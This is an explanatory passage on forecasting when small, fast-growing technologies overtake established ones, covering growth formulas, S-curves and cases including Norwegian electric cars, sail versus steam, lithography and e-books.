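# How Often Small, Fast-Growing Technologies Overtake Established Ones

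## What a crossover forecast is and how to calculate one

A crossover forecast predicts when a small, fast-growing technology will draw level with a large, slow-growing one. People make these forecasts about electric and petrol cars, streaming and cable television, and lately rival ways of training AI models. The question is usually whether a technology that is, say, 100 times smaller than another but growing far faster will overtake it, and if so, when.

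The small technology is the niche and the large one is the incumbent, though both words can also refer to products or firms. The crossover is the date when the two are equal on a stated measure. The gap is the incumbent's size divided by the niche's size at the time of the forecast, so a niche 100 times smaller than the incumbent has a gap of 100.

Most crossover forecasts rest on trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes this as fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future, and adds that success depends on picking a suitable curve. A crossover forecaster fits and extends one curve for the niche and another for the incumbent, then finds where they meet. The simplest curve assumes constant growth, meaning the quantity is multiplied by the same number, called the growth factor, every year. For growth of 30% a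 year, the growth factor is 1.3.

### The formula

Call the gap *G*, the niche's growth factor *g* and the incumbent's growth factor *h*. Each year the niche becomes *g* times larger and the incumbent *h* times larger, so the niche's size relative to the incumbent rises by a factor of *g*/*h*. After *t* years it has risen by (*g*/*h*) to the power *t*. The niche catches up when this factor equals the gap. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *t* gives

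*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*/*h*)

The time to crossover is the logarithm of the incumbent's size relative to the niche's, divided by the logarithm of the niche's growth factor relative to the incumbent's. If the niche grows no faster than the incumbent, their projected lines never meet.

Suppose a hypothetical niche technology grows 40% a year, while an incumbent 100 times its size grows 2%. The ratio of their growth factors is 1.40/1.02, or about 1.373, so the niche's size relative to the incumbent grows about 37% a year. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605 and that of 1.373 is 0.317, and dividing the first by the second gives about 14.5 years until crossover. Halfway through that period, the niche is still only a tenth of the incumbent's size. If the niche grows 20% a year instead, crossover takes about 28 years.

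Published forecasts use the same arithmetic. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, starts from a thousandfold gap, with the smaller technology growing 20-fold a year and the larger one 5-fold. It calculates that the smaller would catch up in five and a half years "if both trends held". Those rounded figures give 5.0 years; a growth factor of 17.5 instead of 20 for the smaller technology would explain the difference.

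The table shows the years to crossover under constant growth.

| Yearly growth, niche against incumbent | Gap of 10 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% against 2% | 14.2 | 28.3 | 42.5 |
| 30% against 2% | 9.5 | 19.0 | 28.5 |
| 40% against 2% | 7.3 | 14.5 | 21.8 |
| 40% against 10% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 28.6 |
| 100% against 2% | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 |

A crossover forecast is usually less sensitive to errors in the gap than to errors in growth. If the niche grows 40% a year, the incumbent grows 2%, and the gap is 200 instead of the assumed 100, the crossover comes 2.2 years later than forecast, because the niche has only one more doubling to make up. If the gap is 100 but the niche grows 30% instead of 40%, the crossover comes 4.4 years late, because the growth error repeats every year. When the errors are of equal proportion, a gap one tenth larger delays the crossover by about 0.3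 years, while growth one tenth lower (36% instead of 40%) delays it by about 1.5. This difference increases with the gap. The gap error matters more only when the gap is below about 2.6, where the niche has nearly caught up.

Slower growth than assumed also delays the crossover by more than equally faster growth brings it forward. In the same example, growth of 30% delays the crossover by 4.4 years, while growth of 50% brings it forward by 2.6 years. A realistic range around a crossover date therefore usually extends further after the date than before it.

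Epoch AI calculated such a range for when AI training runs will reach the longest length that makes economic sense. The time developers spend training the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Epoch estimated the limit at 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2), because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and algorithms. It then drew repeatedly from both sets of estimates and calculated when training time would reach the limit in each draw. The median date was May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That interval spans about four years, even though the growth factor is known to within about 0.1.

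### Logarithmic charts and the S-curve

Forecasters often draw these trends on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity with a constant growth factor rises the same distance every year and therefore appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. The niche and the incumbent become two straight lines with different slopes. In the formula, the logarithm of the gap is the vertical distance between the lines at the start, and the logarithm of *g*/*h* is how much that distance shrinks each year. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of years until the lines cross.

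The same feature makes these charts easy to over-trust. If the invented niche starts at a size of 1, it adds 0.4 in its first year and about 32 in its fourteenth. The two years look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one requires building about 80 times as much. Tankwa (2026) notes more generally in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed.

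A technology can't grow at a constant rate forever, and its growth is usually described by an S-curve instead. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes three stages: slow early growth while few people adopt, rapid growth as awareness spreads, and saturation as the technology runs out of new adopters. The level at which the curve flattens is its ceiling. In the most common version, the logistic curve, early growth is almost exactly exponential, so on a logarithmic chart the line starts out straight and bends only later. The straight part looks the same whether the ceiling is far above the incumbent or far below it. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) found strikingly similar S-curves across 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Tankwa warns against treating the curve as a law or a cause, and regards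 it as a regularity in the data.

### What counts as overtaking

The date the formula gives depends on what is counted, and reasonable choices can put it years apart. In Norway, electric cars took 54.3% of new-car sales in 2020, the first full year in which they outsold all models with combustion engines combined, according to the World Economic Forum's *Norway sets electric vehicle record* (2021). Electrek's *Norway reaches 97% EV sales as EVs now outnumber diesels* reports that among cars on the road, they passed petrol cars only in September 2024 and diesel cars in December 2025. Even then they made up 31.78% of all cars, against 31.76% for diesel, so they were the largest group but well short of a majority.

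The electric share of cars in use lags the electric share of sales because people can keep their cars for a decade or more, as Our World in Data's *One-third of cars on the road in Norway are now electric* points out. China is at an earlier stage of the same transition. Ritchie's *How quickly do electric car sales translate into cars on the road?* notes that electric cars passed half of new sales there in 2025 but make up only 14% of cars on the road. In Ritchie's simple model, the electric share of sales rises five percentage points a year, cars last 15 years, and the total fleet grows 6% a year. Electric cars then pass half of the fleet by 2032 and 90% in the early 2040s. If cars last only ten years, electric cars pass 90% in the late 2030s.

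Power plants raise a similar problem, since forecasters can compare either installed capacity or annual electricity output. Solar farms run at full power for far fewer hours than reactors do, so solar passes nuclear in capacity before it does in output. Tankwa says forecasters should not treat cumulative stocks, annual additions, market shares and substitution as interchangeable measures.

The choice of rival matters as much. American streaming services passed cable television in July 2022, with 34.8% of viewing against 34.4%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Streaming TV viewership tops cable for the first time in Nielsen measurement* (2022). They did not pass cable and broadcast television combined until May 2025, with 44.8% against 44.2%, according to *Streaming Reaches Historic TV Milestone* (2025) by the audience-measurement firm Nielsen. Nielsen expected the lead to reverse for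 a time once the football season began, so a crossover in monthly data can happen more than once.

The crossover date can also depend on how the categories are defined. Electric cars outsold petrol cars in the European Union in December 2025, by 217,898 to 216,492, but the industry's definition of a petrol car excludes hybrids (Lempriere, 2026, *EVs just outsold petrol cars in EU for first time ever*). Counting hybrids as petrol cars would put the crossover later.

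A technology's market share and its absolute size can move in opposite directions. In Norway, the electric share of new cars rose from 79.3% in 2022 to 82.4% in 2023, according to Norwegian Road Federation figures in Stokke (2026), *Bilåret 2025* ("The car year 2025"). The market shrank by more than a quarter that year, so the number of electric cars sold fell from about 138,000 to about 105,000. Shares also can't keep growing by a constant factor for long. Norway's electric share grew by a factor of 1.28 between 2019 and 2020, and at that yearly rate it would have reached 114% of the market by 2023.

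### How the forecast goes wrong

Stokke's yearly counts of each kind of car in use also allow a test of the formula on a real case. At the end of 2020 Norway had 339,831 electric cars and 1,213,840 diesel cars, or 3.6 diesel cars for every electric one. Over the previous year the electric fleet had grown 30.8% and the diesel fleet had shrunk 1.6%. From these numbers, the formula predicts a crossover four and a half years later, in mid-2025. The actual crossover came in early December 2025, about five months later than predicted.

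The forecast was good partly by luck. Electric growth dropped to 15% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Had it stayed at 30.8%, Norway would have had 1.3 million electric cars by the end of 2025 instead of 945,257. The diesel fleet also began to shrink faster, by 4 to 7% a year. At the old rate of 1.6%, about 1.12 million diesel cars would have remained, and the electric fleet would still have been behind. The two errors nearly cancelled out. The same calculation made one year later, using the growth rates of 2021 (35.5% for electric cars, a 3.6% decline for diesel), would have predicted September 2024, which was more than a year too early.

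A crossover forecast can fail in three ways, all of which occur in this case. The niche's growth can slow, as the electric fleet's did after 2022. The forecaster can mismeasure that growth, for instance by mistaking one strong year, such as 2021, for the trend. And the incumbent can change, either by collapsing faster than expected, as diesel did, or by improving and growing in response to the competition, which delays the crossover and may prevent it.

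A larger gap leaves more room for such failures. Norway's electric fleet had to grow less than threefold after 2020 to catch diesel. The invented niche with a gap of 100 has to grow about 133-fold, because the incumbent is also growing, and must sustain 40% annual growth for more than 14 years.

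## Why the gap often fails to close

Technologies rarely keep growing as fast as the niche in the invented example for 14 years, and if growth slows enough, the niche never overtakes the incumbent. The incumbent may also improve in the meantime.

### Why growth slows

The simplest reason is that a technology runs out of buyers. The Bass model, which marketers use to predict sales of new products, expresses this as a formula. Wagenvoort gives the number of new buyers in a year as (*p* + *qN*/*M*)(*M* − *N*), where *N* is the number of people who already own the product and *M* is the number who will ever buy it. Here *p* represents outside influence such as advertising, and *q* represents the influence of existing owners on everyone else.

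Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.4. When a tenth of the eventual buyers own the product, 4.5% of the market buys it that year, so the number of owners grows 45%. When half own it, 10.5% of the market buys it, which is close to the product's peak yearly sales, but the number of owners grows only 21%. When nine tenths own it, the number of owners grows 4%. The growth rate therefore falls from the beginning, even while yearly sales are still rising.

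Factories and trained workers can also run short. Producers have to build plants and train installers before they can sell more, but they risk building too many plants. If a stock of machines grows 40% in a year, that year's output makes up 29% of the enlarged stock. If each machine lasts 35 years, replacing worn-out ones takes only about 3% of the stock a year, so about nine tenths of the factories sit idle when the stock stops growing. Investors who expect this stop adding factories before the market is full.

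Buyers also adopt a new technology first where it is easiest to use, so one that doubles quickly in its best uses may be much harder to extend to others. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, describe how steam vessels began as ferries and tugs on rivers and lakes, then took over mail and passenger routes. Steamships could not compete for long-distance freight until the early 1860s. For wind and solar power, the later obstacles include land, local opposition and the difficulty of fitting variable output into the grid.

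Subsidies become more expensive as the technology they support spreads. If a government pays a fixed amount per unit and the number of units grows 40% a year, the yearly bill is 111 times larger after 14 years. A programme that began as a minor expense becomes a large item in the budget, and the government cuts it or changes the rules. If the technology is not yet cheap enough to sell without the subsidy, its growth drops abruptly.

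### The shape of the slowdown

A single equation covers the common S-curves:

growth rate of *Y* = *k*(1 − (*Y*/*L*)^*β*)

Here *Y* is the technology's current size and *L* is its ceiling, so *Y*/*L* is its diffusion level. The constant *k* is the growth rate when the technology is still tiny, and *β* sets how early the slowdown begins. Growth here means log growth, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 40% growth is 0.336. When *Y* is far below *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, but the bracket falls to zero as *Y* reaches *L*, and growth stops.

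With *β* = 1, the equation gives the logistic curve, which is symmetric about its midpoint. Other values of *β* give the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists first used for the growth of fish and other animals. The Gompertz curve, which dates from an 1825 study of human mortality, is the limit as *β* approaches zero if *k* is replaced by *k*/*β*. Its growth rate is *k* ln(*L*/*Y*), which falls by the same proportion every year from the start, so it never has an exponential phase.

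The table compares the three. The middle columns give the growth rate as a percentage of its value at 1% diffusion. The last column gives the time a niche needs to catch an incumbent that is 100 times its size and not growing. The niche starts at 40% growth and has a ceiling twice the incumbent's size. If its growth stayed at 40%, it would catch up in 13.7 years.

| Curve | Diffusion level with the largest yearly additions | Growth rate at 10% diffusion | At 50% | At 90% | Years to catch the incumbent |
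|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (*β* = 1) | 50% | 91% | 51% | 10% | 15.7 |
| Bertalanffy-Richards (*β* = 2/3) | 46% | 82% | 39% | 7% | 17.5 |
| Gompertz (*β* → 0) | 37% | 50% | 15% | 2% | 32.0 |

All three niches start at the same speed and end at the same size, but the Gompertz niche takes twice as long as the logistic one to catch up. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of growth models, calls the Gompertz pattern front-loaded because its largest additions come earlier on the way to the ceiling.

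Researchers disagree about which curve fits best. Wagenvoort cites a comparison in which the logistic suited American tractors and mobile phones while the Gompertz suited Dutch cars. In Wagenvoort's data on 120 technologies, a Bertalanffy-Richards curve with *β* near 2/3 explained almost 95% of the variation. That would put most technologies much closer to the logistic row of the table than to the Gompertz one. But all 120 had completed their S-curves, so the result describes technologies that succeeded. Forecasters working early in a technology's growth also have to estimate its ceiling, which is much harder.

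### The invented example with slowing growth

If the hypothetical niche technology's log growth rate shrinks by a tenth each year (Gompertz growth), the technology grows 40% in the first year, 35% in the second, 31% in the third and 14% in the tenth. The incumbent still grows 2% a year.

The slowdown is hard to see for the first few years. After three years the niche is 2.5 times its original size, compared with 2.7 times under constant growth. After 14 years it is 13 times its original size, compared with 111 times. Its yearly log growth can never total more than 0.336/0.1 = 3.36, which limits the niche to e^3.36, or about 29 times its starting size. The incumbent started at 100 times the niche's starting size. The niche comes closest after 27 years, when it is 14% as large as the incumbent. After that the incumbent grows faster, so the ratio falls.

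If log growth shrinks by 5% a year instead of 10%, the niche overtakes after 28.5 years, compared with 14.5 years if growth holds steady. If it shrinks by more than about 5.7% a year, the niche never overtakes. Real slowdowns can be much sharper. The log growth of Norway's electric car fleet shrank by about a quarter each year between 2021 and 2024.

### Exponential growth to 1%, then linear

In December 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on energy scenarios at the oil company Shell, proposed in *Nature* that new energy sources follow a regular pattern, which Shell's *growing pains* (2009) summarises. In the best historical cases, a source took about 30 years to go from its first pilot plants to 1% of the world's energy supply, which Kramer and Haigh called "material" scale. It grew 26% a year on average, or about a thousandfold in total. After that, it grew by roughly the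 same amount each year until it reached its final share.

Slides on the National Academies website present the two stages as "laws" and give two reasons for the second: industry avoids building too much capacity and is reluctant to retire equipment that still works.

The switch to linear growth greatly delays a forecast crossover. Suppose a source that supplies 1% of a constant world energy total grew 26% last year, adding about 0.2 percentage points. If it keeps growing 26% a year, it reaches 10% in ten years. If it instead keeps adding the same amount each year, it takes about 44 years. With linear growth, a gap ten times larger takes about ten times as long to close, whereas with exponential growth it only adds a fixed number of years.

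The climate researcher Glen Peters challenged the pattern on Twitter in 2020. In the longer historical record, he found that older energy sources, apart from nuclear power, were still growing exponentially, but more slowly because other sources were crowding them out. On this view, nothing special happens at 1%, and renewables would have room to keep growing if they could displace fossil fuels rather than only add to them.

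Shell answered that year in a blog post whose author had consulted Haigh. Haigh explained that much of the work behind the paper dealt with limits on the supply industry, which the short *Nature* article had no room to describe. In the post's simple model, solar panels last 35 years and eventually supply all the world's energy. If solar kept growing exponentially, it would meet world demand in 2040, but factories would by then be able to make 18,000 gigawatts of panels a year, twice as much as three years earlier. Almost all of that capacity would then become useless, so investors would never build it. In a more realistic version, production levels off at about 3,000 gigawatts a year, installed solar grows linearly for most of the period, and it meets world demand 30 years later.

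The reply gives a good reason for growth to slow before a market is full, but a weaker reason for it to slow at 1%. On the model's exponential path, production doubles about every three years, so it would reach 3,000 gigawatts a year around 2032, when solar would already supply more than a tenth of the world's energy. The argument also depends on investors agreeing on the ceiling. If some expect a higher ceiling, or expect their competitors to close first, they will keep building.

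### Steady growth in pulses

More recent data supports a version of the linear stage for wind and solar power, though not a fixed threshold. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, studied more than 200 countries and found that growth is erratic until the technology supplies about 1% of a country's electricity (a median of 0.8% for onshore wind and 1% for solar). Growth then becomes consistent and accelerates. In many countries it continued at a fairly steady pace for years after its peak, instead of going through the long slowdown that the standard S-curve predicts. This steady growth was interrupted by bursts, which the researchers call pulses, often after a change of policy. Later pulses were faster than the first in China and Australia, but similar or slower in the United States and Japan.

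In this stage, the technology gains roughly the same number of percentage points of a country's electricity supply each year. Its percentage growth therefore falls every year, even without saturation, and forecasts that extend the earlier growth rate will be too high. Forecasts will be too low if they treat a dip between two pulses of growth as the approach to a ceiling.

Jakhmola and colleagues measured both errors by making forecasts with data only up to 2015 and comparing them with the results in 2023, when onshore wind supplied 7% of the world's electricity and solar 5.3%. Extending exponential growth gave 13% for wind and 12% for solar, while fitting a logistic curve gave 5% and 1.5%. Their own model, PROLONG, gave 7.8% and 4.8%. It simulates 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries whose growth comes in one or two pulses, and uses machine learning to find which early national patterns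 go with which global outcomes. PROLONG also beat the simpler methods on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. Over short periods, though, industry forecasts based on lists of actual projects are usually more accurate, and PROLONG can't anticipate abrupt political shifts.

The same data offers a rough test of Kramer and Haigh's threshold. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so wind and solar each supplied a little over 1% of world energy in 2023. Global additions of onshore wind had already peaked or levelled off by the researchers' measure, as the 1% rule predicts, but solar additions were still accelerating.

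In the median projection of a model built on the experience of more than 200 countries, solar supplies 12.3% of world electricity in 2030 and 20.8% in 2050. The 90% range for 2050 is about 10% to 47%, so solar could end up anywhere from a minor source to the largest one.

### Which technologies spread fastest

Some technologies climb their S-curves much faster than others. To find out why, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026, *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*) used HATCH, a public dataset of historical technology adoption. Their version contained 5,990 national series covering 130 technologies in 228 countries. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and measured speed by the curve's steepness, *k*.

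The median *k* was 0.16, which means a technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If the logistic curve holds from the start, this implies early growth of about 17% a year. At 40% a year, the invented niche would go from 10% to 90% in 13 years, so it is growing fast by historical standards before any slowdown begins.

Smaller, cheaper, simpler and more standardised products spread faster, as did those that needed less material and wore out sooner. Newer technologies also spread faster, with the median time from 10% to 90% falling from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, commercialised in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. Technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that did something new, which is the most relevant result for crossover forecasts. A niche technology in a crossover forecast is usually in the slower group,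 because it has to win over people who already own something that works.

The findings are a weak guide to any single technology. Only 1,750 of the 5,990 series could be fitted well enough to use, and no combination of characteristics explained more than 32% of the differences in speed. Some effects were also unstable. Individuals adopted faster than firms, but firms were faster once Greene and colleagues accounted for the cost of each unit. The researchers acknowledge that HATCH has a survivorship bias, because it covers only technologies that got far enough for someone to publish adoption figures. Their results therefore apply to technologies that have already succeeded in the market.

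Speed in this sense also doesn't indicate final size, because *k* measures how quickly a technology approaches its ceiling, however low that is. *Growth dynamics of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2010) gives the example of cars, which took more than a century to go from 10% to 90% of their estimated ceiling in the United States and less than 20 years in Japan. But the Japanese ceiling was much lower, and in the 1990s Japan had about as many cars per person as the United States had in the 1930s. Wilson describes a general pattern in which countries that adopt a technology later adopt it faster but end up with less of it. Forecasts that extend the rapid growth of a late market will therefore tend to be too high.

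### When the incumbent improves

An incumbent can improve enough to take customers back. T&D World's *Estimating the Pace of Low-Carbon Technology Adoption* describes a modelling study in which a carbon tax made nuclear power only slightly cheaper than fossil fuels. In the model, nuclear power expanded and then shrank because fossil technology had improved. Wind power followed a similar path.

Economists call it the "sailing ship effect" when a threatened technology improves because of the threat. The name comes from 19th-century merchant shipping, where sail and steam competed for about 60 years. In *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) used records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 to estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70%. The usual explanation for sail's long survival is that shipbuilders responded to steam by making much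 better sailing ships.

Historians disagree about whether the sailing ship effect, in which competition from a new technology spurs improvements in the old one, actually happened. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly classic cases and found the effect in neither. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, found no trace of it in the shipping case itself. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) concluded from a new statistical analysis of competition between sail and steam that the effect was real.

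Whether one technology appears to influence another can depend on the statistical test. Damásio and Mendonça tested whether changes in the average size of British sailing ships helped to predict changes in the average size of steamships, or the reverse, using yearly data from 1865 to 1914. A standard linear test found no link in either direction. They then sorted the same data into five states and modelled the chances of moving between them, which allows for less regular relationships, and found that one technology did tend to follow the other. Fifty yearly observations are few for such a flexible method, and size is only one aspect of how good a ship is.

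Part of the disagreement is about whether competition from steam made sailing ships improve. They were already improving before steam was a serious rival. In *Speed Under Sail During the Early Industrial Revolution*, Kelly and Ó Gráda used daily log entries from 1750 to 1850 and found that British naval and East India Company ships became considerably faster in moderate to strong winds after the 1770s. They credit copper-covered hulls, introduced in the 1780s, and probably later changes to sails and rigging. Whether steam caused any of the later progress matters less to forecasters than to historians of innovation, because a better incumbent delays the crossover either way.

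Steam also created work for sailing ships. Early steamships burned so much coal that they had to refuel on long voyages, and they were too inefficient to stock the coaling stations themselves. According to *The Collier Problem*, an article on maritime history, sailing ships had to carry the coal, so for a time every long steamship route increased demand for sail. Steam eventually overtook sail, and diesel later replaced steam in merchant shipping.

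### Lithography: when the whole system has to be ready

Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, explain why some better technologies take over quickly and others never do. They studied lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon chips. A lithography tool shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. Printing narrower lines fits more circuits on a chip.

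Better performance did not guarantee that a new generation of lithography tool would take over quickly, or at all. Ten new generations went on sale between 1972 and 2009, and each printed finer lines than the dominant generation at the time, which was what the well-informed customers wanted. Some took over quickly, including projection, G-line and 193-nanometre immersion. Others, including I-line and the 248- and 193-nanometre generations, took far longer. Electron-beam, X-ray and 157-nanometre lithography never took over, despite years of development.

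Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by what each tool depends on. A new tool can't reach its full performance until chipmakers have masks and resists that work with it, while better lenses, masks and resists can keep improving the old tool. Substitution should be fastest when the new tool works with existing masks and resists and the old one has little room to improve, and slowest when the new tool needs new masks and resists and the old one can still get better. If the new tool needs masks and resists that aren't ready but the old one has reached its limit, very little should change for years, and then chipmakers should switch suddenly. If the new tool is ready but the old one is still improving, the two should coexist for a long time.

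Improvements to an old lithography tool can let it match or beat a newer one. The narrowest line a tool can print is *k*₁*λ*/*NA*, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* describes the lens, and *k*₁ depends on the mask and the resist. Moving from 248- to 193-nanometre light narrows the lines by 22%. But if better masks and resists lower *k*₁ by 22%, the 248-nanometre tool prints the same lines, and its owners have no reason to replace it. Similarly, engineers found they could make a 193-nanometre tool print narrower lines than a 157-nanometre one by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens the light's effective wavelength to about 134 nanometres.

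To classify the ten cases, the researchers interviewed 32 industry experts, read decades of technical literature and obtained detailed sales data, and they report strong support for their predictions. But ten cases from one industry is a small sample, and the researchers rated each generation's difficulties as high or low after the outcomes were known. They also counted only tools that reached the market, which leaves out ion-beam and electron-projection lithography, both abandoned in the laboratory. The industry's failure rate was therefore at least three in ten. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the next generation, entered mass production only around 2019, after decades of work, and chipmakers still print many less demanding layers with older tools.

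### Flash memory and hard disks

Hard disks have kept a large part of the data storage market by getting cheaper. Flash memory, which stores data on chips, is much faster and has replaced hard disks in portable music players and almost all new laptops. Flash overtook hard disks in the number of drives sold around 2020, but hard disks still account for most of the storage capacity sold, because large data centres keep most of their data on them.

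Price per terabyte explains the split, and the crossover formula works for prices too. Suppose flash costs five times as much per terabyte as disk and gets 20% cheaper every year. If disk prices stood still, flash would match them in about seven years. If disks got 10% cheaper a year, it would take almost 14. If disks also got 20% cheaper a year, flash would never catch up. Disk makers have kept raising capacity, most recently by using a laser to heat the disk's surface briefly during recording, and have sold drives of more than 30 terabytes since 2024.

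### E-books and print

E-books show how a new technology can stop growing while the established one does very little. American e-book sales more than doubled in each of the three years to 2011, when print still outsold them by roughly six to one. At that rate, they would have caught up with print around 2014. Instead, they levelled off at about a fifth of trade publishers' revenue and later fell to around a tenth. The true share is higher because these figures leave out many self-published books, which sell mostly as e-books, but print still leads by a wide margin.

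E-books first grew among the readers they suited best, especially people who read many romance and crime novels. Most of these readers switched within a few years. People buying illustrated books, children's books or gifts had much less reason to switch, and the fast growth in the first group was almost no evidence that they would. In the 2011 manuscript of their study, Adner and Kapoor list e-books among the technologies that were taking years or decades to replace their rivals, and the Segway scooter among those that had shrunk to a small niche. After a decade and a half, e-books have a lasting market much smaller than print's, which fits neither description.

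## What the first years of data can and cannot show

By 2011, sales figures showed how fast American e-books were growing but gave almost no indication of where the growth would stop. A few years of data can give a fair estimate of a small technology's growth rate, but its chance of overtaking an established one also depends on where its growth stops, and early data usually contain very little information about that.

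### Why a low ceiling and a high one look alike

On a logistic curve, a technology's size at time *t* is

*Y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date at which the technology reaches half its ceiling. Long before that date, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and *Y* is almost exactly *L*e^(−*kt*₀) multiplied by e^(*kt*). The data then reveal *k* and the product *L*e^(−*kt*₀), but not *L* itself. A curve with twice the ceiling and a later midpoint has nearly the same early history. At 40% growth, the midpoint only has to move two years.

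Two hypothetical niches both start at a size of 1 and grow at about 40% a year at first, but one has a ceiling of 50 and the other a ceiling of 5,000. Their sizes are 2.65 and 2.74 after three years, 4.9 and 5.4 after five years, and 35 and 109 after 14 years. If an incumbent starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, the second niche overtakes it in the fifteenth year, and the first never does.

The only early sign of a ceiling is a slight slowdown. Under logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the diffusion level, so a niche that began growing at 40% a year is still growing at about 38% when it reaches 5% of its ceiling. Ordinary variation, such as the jump in the growth of Norway's electric car fleet between 2020 and 2021, easily hides a change that small.

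### How far off the early fits are

Wagenvoort measured the problem with simulated technologies whose true ceilings were set in advance. Each followed a logistic curve with early growth of about 35% a year, plus random noise that typically moved a yearly figure by about 10%. Wagenvoort gave the fitting method 50 yearly observations, ending at a chosen diffusion level between 1% and 95%, and repeated this 10,000 times for each end point.

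The median estimate of the growth rate was within about 1% of the truth at every stage, but with data up to 5% diffusion, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 0.4 times the true value. The middle half of the ceiling estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times the true value. The fitted curves also reached their midpoint about three years too early. They followed the true path until roughly 20% diffusion and then fell below it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve.

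Those results came from a fitting method that matched how the simulation generated noise, a match a real forecaster can't count on. Wagenvoort also tried the more common method, which minimises squared errors in the raw sizes. That method's median estimate at 5% diffusion was better, 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the truth. A few fits gave ceilings around 50 times too high, so the average forecast was far too high even though most forecasts were too low.

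Underestimating a niche's ceiling can lead a forecaster to predict that it won't overtake an incumbent when it will. Suppose the niche's true ceiling is twice the size of an incumbent that isn't growing. The niche will overtake, but a fit that estimates the ceiling at 0.4 of its true value puts it at only 0.8 of the incumbent's size. In Wagenvoort's first set of simulations, more than half of the fits at 5% diffusion would have led a forecaster to conclude that the niche would never catch up.

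Collecting more data at the same stage helps only a little. When Wagenvoort doubled the number of observations to 100, the estimates at 5% diffusion became less scattered, but the data still weren't enough to identify the ceiling. Fifty observations that ran up to 20% diffusion were more useful, because by then the curve had begun to bend.

The size of the bias depends on the kind of noise. With Gompertz curves, it disappeared by about 20% diffusion. When the noise was about 10% of size and the fitting method matched it, the bias almost vanished even at early stages, and returned only when Wagenvoort raised the noise to 25%. The wide scatter of the common method is therefore a more reliable reason for caution than the figure of 0.4.

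Wagenvoort connects the bias to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. An S-curve fitted to early data tends to produce the same errors, because it slightly overstates growth and greatly understates the ceiling. If so, some of the pessimism in old technology forecasts came from the statistical method rather than the forecasters' judgement.

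The thesis also proposes a correction, in which the forecaster fits a curve, simulates many technologies with the fitted growth rate and noise, measures how far short their estimated ceilings fall at that stage, and scales up the original estimate by that proportion. In the simulations, this brought the median estimate at 5% diffusion close to the true ceiling, with the middle half of estimates between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. When Wagenvoort doubled the noise, the corrected medians at 1 to 5% diffusion were only 0.3 to 0.8 of the true ceiling. Real data can be noisier still. For the electric share of the world's new-car sales, Wagenvoort estimated from 15 observations that the noise was about four times the level in the main simulations. The corrected curve rises from about 20% of sales in 2024 to about 70% by 2030, but Wagenvoort presents it as a demonstration of the method, not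 a reliable forecast.

Fitted S-curves can underestimate growth where extended exponentials overestimate it, as happened for wind and solar power in the backtest by Jakhmola and colleagues. Forecasters can calculate a crossover date both ways to see roughly how much it depends on the S-curve's ceiling, but the actual date may not fall between the two.

Early S-curve forecasts can also fail badly in either direction. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of research papers in many technical fields using both S-curves and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends recent movements in a series without assuming a ceiling. The two methods were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve errors were about a hundred times larger. The researchers point out that a forecast is most useful at the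 start of a technology's growth, when there is the least data to fit, and that by the time the fit is reliable, most of the growth has already happened.

### A backtest on 120 technologies

Forecasters can reduce these errors by using information from other technologies. Wagenvoort, Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer tested this on the 120 mature technologies with similar S-curves. They ran a backtest, hiding all data from after each technology reached 5% of its eventual ceiling and forecasting the rest of the curve. They repeated this from 10%, 25% and 50%. They required at least five observations before each starting point, which left 68 technologies at 5% and all 120 at 50%.

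Their method is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values and narrows the range as data come in. The researchers took the starting ranges for the growth rate and the noise from the whole collection of technologies. They gave every technology the same curve shape, the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with *β* = 2/3, because the shape can't be estimated reliably from a short series. The method produces a probability distribution for each future year, and the median is the point forecast.

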